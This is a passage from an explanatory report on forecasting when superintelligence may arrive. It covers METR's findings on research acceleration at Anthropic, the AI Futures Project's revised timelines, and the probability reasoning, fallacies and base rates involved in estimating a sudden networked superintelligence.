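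2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of the amount of research work. To make software improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to raise the effective amount of work four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is therefore a factor of ten.

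On this estimate, it is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many it hired.

The result is sensitive to the second step. If progress depended more on researchers' work than on experiments, and so grew with the two-thirds power of that work, the work would have to increase by a factor of only about 3 to 5. If progress depended more on experiments, and so grew with the cube root of the work, the factor would be 8 to 27.

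Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, which is similar to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and calibrated answers are hard to get. METR's own measurements found that AI made software developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. That was probably too low, since developers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part.

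Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who accepts 800 lines from an agent may have solved the same problem that a colleague once solved in 100.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning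 threshold.

Cotra also writes that a naive extrapolation of the present acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that each gain in ability keeps speeding up the next. Cotra has also called for far more and far better evidence.

### How the AI Futures Project gets from a doubling to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They wrote it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

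Lifland and colleagues begin by separating AI's contribution to faster progress from everything else. If Anthropic progresses twice as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, adding that share to the original speed gives an AI speed-up of 1.8. Using the 80% as an exponent instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. They use 1.7. In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up progress this much until five months later.

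The figure surprised them because in August even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. They then used six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it carries forward | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's recent progress in choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
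| Labour uplift | Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at different levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Feedback from better AI to faster software research | Some time in 2027 |
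| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments. An agent might program a hundred experiments in an afternoon but be unable to tell which five are worth running. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent improvement in this ability along a straight line and arrive at July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The method leaves out any further acceleration from automation.

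The labour-uplift method is easiest to follow in a version that the group used in August to forecast an automated coder. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, U the factor at which they would no longer be needed, and D the time in which u − 1 doubles. The wait is then

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. The fraction is 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, so the wait is 21 months and the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If D were 3.5 months, it would arrive in November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, close to the top of METR's measurements, the automated coder would arrive in May 2029, so the dispute about staff surveys greatly affects the date.

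The date from the index-points method depends on how much AI was already contributing a year ago. If it was contributing almost nothing, its effect has grown very fast and the milestone arrives in July 2027. If the employees' own estimates are right, AI was already helping, so its effect has grown more slowly and the milestone arrives in December. Benjamin Todd, founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, separately extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

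Tom Davidson's simple model puts superintelligence about a year from now and implies that the superhuman researcher would come first. The model assumes that better software alone can sustain the feedback, which is uncertain.

### The filtered model

The AI Futures Model is meant to represent the whole process, including how automation affects later progress. It contains many uncertain quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves and how much experiments limit researchers. Its developers set a range for each. The program draws a value from every range, simulates the resulting future, and repeats this many times, so experiments might severely slow progress in one simulated future and barely slow it in another.

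After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. This is earlier than the research-taste method alone predicts, because in the typical future they kept, AI already has the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026, and automation then speeds up progress further.

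They then also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2 in May. This made the dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the first set of futures. The check is useful because it uses the recent trend as well as the latest value, but it also shows how much the result depends on one more past value.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that it selected futures that were very unlikely under Kokotajlo's version of the model in August. In that version, the chance of reaching a speed-up of 1.7 in time was below 4%. The unlikely settings may have been correct, or the model may leave something out, in which case the surviving futures match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but could not reach a firm conclusion.

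The group's final forecasts are judgements that take account of all these results and other evidence. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If the expert-beating AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under that assumption, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it past then, its overall chance is 40% (80% of 50%). A slowdown is a real possibility, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

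Most of the six dates rely on what METR or Anthropic's employees reported about one company, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates would move later together. The low end of METR's range is 1.3, and at that value AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure for May, so AI's contribution would not have grown over the summer, and much of the case for 2027 would be lost.

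### Reasons to expect slower progress

The most direct reason for doubt comes from research OpenAI published later in November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in how fast its models improve. AI was still very useful to its staff, many of whom used computing resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI may get less out of AI assistance than Anthropic does. Or Anthropic may have started further behind and been catching up, which would make its acceleration look larger than the industry's. In either case, the 1.7 estimate is for one company and may not apply to others.

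In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares AI's benchmark results with its work inside AI companies. METR's best-known benchmark measures tasks by how long they take a person. By early 2026, AI could do tasks of about four hours on it with 80% success. But on real requests from the companies' own staff, AI models reached 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

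Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, whereas an expert who already knows the code might be ten times as fast. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Even the full gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the length of real tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, or five years if it doubled every year. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

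Short tasks at OpenAI are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, because METR attributed the acceleration mainly to AI helping people. An agent that often fails at a 30-minute task can still save a researcher many hours if its mistakes are easy to spot. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without a person spotting its mistakes, so Naam's data are better evidence against a fully automated researcher in early 2027 than against a doubling of progress now.

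Faster growth in spending and other inputs also appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites. METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute, but companies can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. If spending is the main cause, progress would slow when investors provide less money, whereas AI's own contribution might continue to grow.

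A new kind of model can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. So acceleration is not unique to Anthropic, but it does not have to come from AI doing the research. A speedup from one invention may fade once every company has adopted it.

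### Other forecasters

Mowshowitz took METR's report seriously but changed forecast less than the AI Futures Project did. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against expecting full superintelligence that year. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree by perhaps a year about the most likely date, but both are much further from people who expect ordinary progress.

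In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Futunn. The term often means an AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a company target, not a probability, and an AI could "further progress", in OpenAI's words, while still needing human colleagues.

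Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking in a personal capacity, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows a government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow by next May an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think such events are more likely to be years away. A disaster that deadly would not require superintelligence, because agents that are poor at most other work could cause one by breaking into a power grid.

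Anthropic, OpenAI and their employees know more about unreleased models than anyone else, but they have reasons to impress investors or influence regulation. Outside forecasters have fewer such incentives and less information. When they rely on a company's data, they may repeat its mistakes.

### Platforms, panels and surveys

Combining many people's forecasts reduces reliance on a handful of forecasters. On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities or dates for a question with written rules for deciding the answer. The site combines their forecasts and can score them once the event has happened or the deadline has passed. An expert panel puts the same questions to the same specialists at intervals, which shows how their views change as new evidence arrives. A survey can reach thousands of AI researchers, including many who never publish forecasts, though most of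 them may have spent only a few minutes on the question.

The combined figure can hide wide disagreement. If five people expect superintelligence in 2028 and five expect it in 2050, the median is 2039, a year none of them expects. People will also give earlier dates when asked when AI "can" do all jobs than when asked when it "does" them. Those who answered before 5 November could not have taken METR's report into account, but they also could not have overreacted to it.

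Even a single forecaster's median can hide great uncertainty. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030, but the 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland therefore saw a real possibility that one would arrive within a year and a substantial chance that it would take decades.

### What these forecasts leave out

These forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain level of ability, not the probability that superintelligence will arise from a network of separately owned agents. They mostly assume that an AI company will develop that ability. For example, the definition of a superhuman AI researcher refers to a company's choice between its human staff and its own AI, and METR measured how Anthropic's models contribute to Anthropic's research.

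Even if large groups of agents did this research for the company, the forecasts could come true without any network becoming superintelligent.

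## From a general forecast to a probability for the networked route

A general forecast of superintelligence is only one part of an estimate for a sudden, networked one. A forecaster also has to judge how likely it is that superintelligence would arise from a group of agents, that nobody would have planned the group's ability, and that the change would take months or less. These judgements affect the answer more than the general forecast does, and there is much less evidence to base them on.

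### Multiplying four probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose there is a 30% chance of snow tomorrow, and trains run late on 80% of snowy days. The chance of both snow and a late train is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Multiplying instead by the share of trains that run late on all days, say 10%, would give 3%, which is far too low.

The same rule works for longer chains. Let S mean that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2029, G that a group is the route, U that the group's ability is unplanned, and F that the change is fast enough to count as sudden. The vertical bar means "given":

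P(S, G, U and F) = P(S) × P(G | S) × P(U | S, G) × P(F | S, G, U).

This equation is always true, but it doesn't determine which numbers to use. The three sets below are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

| | Low set | Middle set | High set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by the end of 2029 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| A group is the route, given superintelligence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nobody planned it, given such a group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
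| The change is sudden, given all of the above | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the whole event | 0.02% | 0.84% | 11.7% |

Under the middle set, superintelligence arrives within the forecast period in 3,500 of 10,000 possible futures. In 1,050 of those, it comes from a group of AI agents. Nobody planned the group's ability in 210 of these 1,050 futures, and in 84 of the 210 the change is also sudden.

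The highest answer is 585 times the lowest. The general forecast of superintelligence accounts for a factor of 6.5, and the other three numbers together account for a factor of 90. If two people agreed on 35% for superintelligence, but one took the other three numbers from the low set and the second took them from the high set, they would get 0.07% and 6.3%.

### What evidence there is for each number

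The closest published figures for superintelligence itself are Lifland and colleagues' estimates of a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, and the estimates assume no deliberate slowdown, but this report's deadline is two years later. Genewein and colleagues calculate that current trends would multiply effective computing power by about 1,000 by the end of the decade, but they think progress under the current approach could equally well reach its natural limits by then.

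*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into steps, found ten speakers who argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another argued that improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere. These arguments predate the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, but they still matter for the jump from superhuman programming to superhuman work in nearly every field, about which the Anthropic data provide little evidence.

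The chance that superintelligence would arise from a group of agents depends partly on prices. According to Genewein and colleagues, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, depending on the study. They expect this to lead to cheap, interchangeable suppliers of mental work, which would favour large groups of agents. But they note that the most useful work may require bigger and more expensive models, and that developers may use much of the new computing power for research.

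Evans and colleagues go further, writing that the intelligence explosion is "already here", partly in the debates inside reasoning models and partly in people's work with AI. On this broad view, almost any superintelligence would come from a group. Under the narrower, scorable definition, a model that debates with itself is a single member, and a partnership in which people do much of the thinking is not a group of AI agents. Someone can therefore accept the social theory of intelligence and still give the networked route a low probability.

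Evidence about teams also needs sorting, because much of it concerns teams that somebody organised. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result that is better than the best member's, achieved without a hierarchy or protocol set in advance. In symbols, if agent i working alone produces a result of quality fᵢ, and g is the quality of the group's result, then

g > max(f₁, …, fₙ).

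A team directed by an orchestrator fails this test no matter how well it performs, so its success is evidence for a group route to superintelligence but not for an unplanned one. The threshold is also very low. A group whose best member scores 60 passes by scoring 61, though it may be far from superintelligent.

The best evidence that the ability could arise without anyone planning it is the OpenAI group of July 2026, which organised itself within days. The main evidence against this is Moltbook, where most posts got no reply. Lu and colleagues describe Moltbook as a natural experiment, because earlier controlled studies had used only tens of agents that followed fixed protocols. A better-designed site might still give a different result.

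Jørgensen and colleagues warn that simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with its own goals. They also mention that competing agents may exhaust a shared resource, which would be unplanned but would not show that the group had any unusual ability. Companies have strong reasons to build capable groups deliberately. A group that outperformed every large organisation would be worth a great deal of money, so somebody would probably be trying to make one.

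The probability that the change would be sudden is the hardest number to support with data. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual or abrupt, but don't say which is more likely. The deadline helps a little. Someone who expects human-level AI late in the period should choose a higher probability, because little time would remain for a gradual change.

### How the numbers depend on each other

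News that raises one of the four numbers can lower another, so estimating them separately and multiplying them can give the wrong probability. The clearest example is fast progress inside one company, which makes superintelligence more likely but makes an unplanned network a less likely source of it.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there is a 30% chance that one company's research accelerates sharply (the fast world) and a 70% chance that no company pulls ahead (the slow world). In the fast world, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and it would be an unplanned group of agents in 2% of those cases. In the slow world, it has a 10% chance of arriving by then, and it would be an unplanned group in 20% of those cases.

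1. The chance of superintelligence is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%.
2. The chance that it comes from an unplanned group is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1.9%.
3. Someone who ignored the connection would average the 2% and the 20%, weighted by the chances of the two worlds, and get 14.6%. Multiplying this by 31% gives 4.5%, more than twice the right answer.

Suppose new evidence raises the chance of the fast world to 60%. The chance of superintelligence jumps from 31% to 52%, but the chance that it comes from an unplanned group falls slightly, to about 1.8%. If such a change would be sudden 80% of the time in the fast world and 30% of the time in the slow one, the probability of a sudden superintelligence from an unplanned group still rises, from 0.8% to 1.0%. That is an increase of about a quarter, compared with two thirds for superintelligence overall.

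METR's findings at Anthropic are this kind of evidence. They are a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but raising the probability of the networked route in the same proportion is probably a mistake.

### When a chain gives too low an answer

Breaking an event into many steps can make it look less likely than it is, an error known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose an event needs ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The event then has about a 60% chance. A forecaster who cautiously gives each step only 80% would get about 11%.

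A less obvious cause is failing to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone thinks agents gain little from teamwork and therefore gives the group route a 5% chance. To estimate the chance that the group would be unplanned, they have to imagine that connected agents did outperform every large organisation. They would then have been wrong about teamwork, and perhaps also about how readily agents organise themselves. An estimate based on their current opinion of agents would therefore be too low.

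But thinking that world through doesn't always raise the probability. If teamwork between agents turned out to be that powerful, companies might have noticed early and built such groups deliberately, which would make an unplanned one less likely.

Multiplication is still reasonable despite the fallacy, because the equation is correct, the chain has only four numbers, and all four conditions are necessary by definition. Adding a fifth number for the chance that agents get a common marketplace would lower the answer without justification, since a network might form without one.

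### When a story gives too high an answer

A detailed story can have the opposite effect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

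Of the students, 85% chose the second statement. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They say people make it because they judge how well a description fits and treat the fit as a probability.

One objection is that the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking another group to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to read it that way. Still, 82% rated the more detailed statement as more likely. Training helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

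Their study of forecasters is more relevant to AI. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the typical answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The added condition more than tripled the estimate when it should have lowered it.

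Tversky and Kahneman suggest that adding a cause makes people think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion might well have led to a break in relations, so the whole story seemed plausible even though the invasion was unlikely.

People can make the same mistake with stories about networked AI. Suppose a software firm releases a better orchestrator, thousands of businesses install it within a week, and by the summer their agents outperform every research institute. This story must be less likely than the statement that a networked superintelligence will arrive by 2029, because it is only one of the ways the statement could come true. But it may feel more likely, because each event seems to lead to the next. The attack on Hugging Face makes this mistake more likely by giving people a real and memorable picture of agents organising themselves.

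Tversky and Kahneman still recommend scenarios for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to judge probability. They also found that people make the mistake less often when they think about numbers of cases, which is one reason to count futures out of 10,000.

### Routes that nobody listed

Another way to estimate the event is to list the ways it could happen and add up their chances. A market in agents' services might become superintelligent, the internal agents of several companies might start working together, or a self-copying program might spread and grow more capable. If these routes had chances of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.1% and could not happen together, the total would be 0.8%. Someone who considered only the market would estimate 0.4%, and even the longer list leaves out any route that nobody has imagined.

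Research on fault trees suggests that people rarely correct for this. A fault tree is a diagram of the things that could go wrong with a system, such as the battery, fuel and ignition problems that might stop a car from starting. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what a tree had left out. If the ignition branch is missing, people should give more weight to "all other problems", but they add far too little. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still did not fully correct for what was missing.

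Multiplying the four numbers avoids some of this, because "a group is the route" covers every kind of group, including those nobody has thought of. But forecasters estimate its probability from the groups that come to mind. A separate allowance for unknown routes would help, though its size would also be a guess.

### Starting from base rates

The alternative is to ignore the details and ask how often similar things have happened. For an event that has never happened, the simplest method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

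Suppose each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n years without a success, the chance for the next year is

1/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession treats the record as if it included two extra years, one with a success and one without. After n years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

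AI research dates from 1956. If the years from 1956 to 2026 count as 71 failures to produce a superintelligence, the chance of success in the three years to the end of 2029 is 3/75, or 4%. This estimate covers superintelligence of any kind, so the networked route would have to be less likely.

But the same rule gives very different answers depending on when the count begins. The count could start in 1991, when the Web became public, because a networked superintelligence needs a network. With 36 failures since then, the chance would be 3/40, or 7.5%. Someone who thought that agents needed a common standard could start in 2025, just after Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol. There would then be only two failures, and the chance would be 3/6, or 50%.

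Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, identified the main fault in Laplace's rule. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Applied in 1956, when the field was founded, it would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible starting value, the "first-trial probability". If this is 1/K, the chance of success in the next m years is

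m/(K + n + m − 1),

when the evidence from past failures has the same weight as in Laplace's rule, which is the case K = 2. Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative prior", because it uses a little information about similar projects but none about how close researchers seem to be. It is a starting point that other evidence should then change.

With K = 300, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 is 3/373, or 0.8%. The starting date now matters much less. Counting from 2025 instead of 1956 gives 3/304, or about 1%.

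### Which past cases to compare

The value of K has to come from a comparison class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Davidson used four such classes to estimate the chance, as of 2020, that AGI would arrive by 2036.

| Comparison class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% or 12% |
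| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 (conservative) | Below 8.9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the arguments from all four reference classes fairly weak. The most relevant class includes eleven successful projects that took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data but is the least similar to AGI.

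The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year counts as one, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Counting growth in the total amount of research instead raises this to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. Davidson combined the methods into a central estimate of 8%, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%.

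Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) also concludes that the choice of comparison classes greatly affects the result. A commenter on the forum version called the method useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI is. That goes too far, because Davidson chooses the starting value to fit a judgement such as "a 10% chance within 20 years", so it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But that judgement still needs a basis.

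In 2021, Davidson thought the method's near-term results were too high because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. That argument is much weaker now. Recent forecasts are much higher than the base rate of about 1% for superintelligence by 2029, mainly because they use evidence that the method deliberately leaves out, such as how much research AI already does.

For the networked route, there is no comparable evidence to correct a poor choice of reference class. If the class is networks that people thought might become intelligent, and its members are USENET, the Web and Moltbook, Laplace's rule gives the next such network a 20% chance of becoming intelligent after those three failures. If the class includes a hundred large online platforms, the chance falls to about 1%. Markets and scientific communities make a networked superintelligence look more plausible, because they became more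 capable than any member without a single planner, but they developed slowly. Ambitious technologies, as a class, point towards a deliberate project instead.

The facts about AI agents don't determine which of these comparison classes to use. A forecaster who gives a single probability for the networked route should therefore state the comparison class and the four numbers behind it, so others can see which of these they dispute.

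## Why confidence over so short a horizon is hard to justify

People have good reason to trust a probability if the forecaster has done well on similar questions, if the method has passed tests on new data, or if several people have reached the same answer from separate evidence. Weather forecasts meet all three conditions. General forecasts of superintelligence meet them only in part, and estimates for a sudden networked superintelligence by the end of 2029 meet none.

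### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 10 of 20 days. Ana gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Ben gives an 80% chance on ten days, and it rains on eight of them. He gives a 20% chance on the other ten, and it rains on two. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

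The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both qualities. If pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over N events is

B = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.25. Ben scores 0.04 on each of the 16 days when he favored the correct outcome and 0.64 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.16. If Carl favored the same outcomes as Ben but said 100% or 0% each time, he would average 0.20, because he would score 1 on each of the four days he was wrong.

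Forecasts of AGI, let alone of a networked superintelligence, can't be checked against a record of past outcomes, as daily weather forecasts can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models mostly drafted and researchers checked, point out that someone can be well calibrated on next year's AI test scores and still be poor at predicting when AGI will arrive. AI researchers know the technology but may not be good forecasters. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, often know less about AI. There are no data on how much weight to give each group's forecasts.

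Waiting until 2030 won't do much to show which estimate is right either. The illustrative estimates for the networked route ranged from 0.02% to 11.7%. If no superintelligence arises that way by the deadline, the evidence will favour the lowest estimate over the highest by a factor of only about 1.13 (0.9998/0.883). Favouring an estimate of 1% over one of 5% by 20 to 1 would take about 73 similar but independent questions, all with the answer "no".

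### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

Few forecasters have published as many dated forecasts as the AI Futures Project, so its record is a good test of how stable such forecasts are. The scenario it released in April 2025 had AI fully automating coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion late that year, according to the group's *Our first project*. This was faster than the group's middle estimate. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 by then, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

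The group has changed its milestones along the way, so the rows below are comparable only where the milestone is the same.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-beating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Expert-beating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
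| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new one, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

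The forecast dates began to move earlier again in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites both better results on METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete and a change of judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year after being impressed by a new Anthropic model.

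In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident", partly because three ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive had given similar dates. They admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. They were still very uncertain. Each forecaster gave a date by which they were 90% sure an automated coder would exist: April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070.

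Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues, and by November that date had moved to 2027. The new evidence was relevant to the same assumption that had pushed the dates back in December.

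A 4% event is not proof of a bad model, since one in 25 such events should happen. METR's figure is also an estimate and could be too high. But the surprise should still reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone in August thought there was an 80% chance that the model was sound and a 20% chance that it left out something important, in which case a speed-up of this size had a 30% chance. Once the speed-up is known, the chance that the model left out something important rises to

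(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 65%.

Forecasts changed even more in earlier years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November.

Press reports have made the revisions harder to follow. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years. As the AI Futures Project pointed out, the reports compared two different things, the most likely year in the old forecast and a result from the new model. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance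 doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

### AI forecasts that have been settled

The best record of AI forecasts made before ChatGPT comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

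Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the specialists gave the results that occurred chances of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where lower is better, and an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

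The same forecasters expected too much of green technology, so these four AI questions don't show that they always underestimate new technology. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Better language models also helped with all four AI questions, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

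Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. It would put the chance of a networked superintelligence at zero, and that forecast would score very well every year until one appeared.

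The Forecasting Research Institute also used the tournament to test whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of existential risk.

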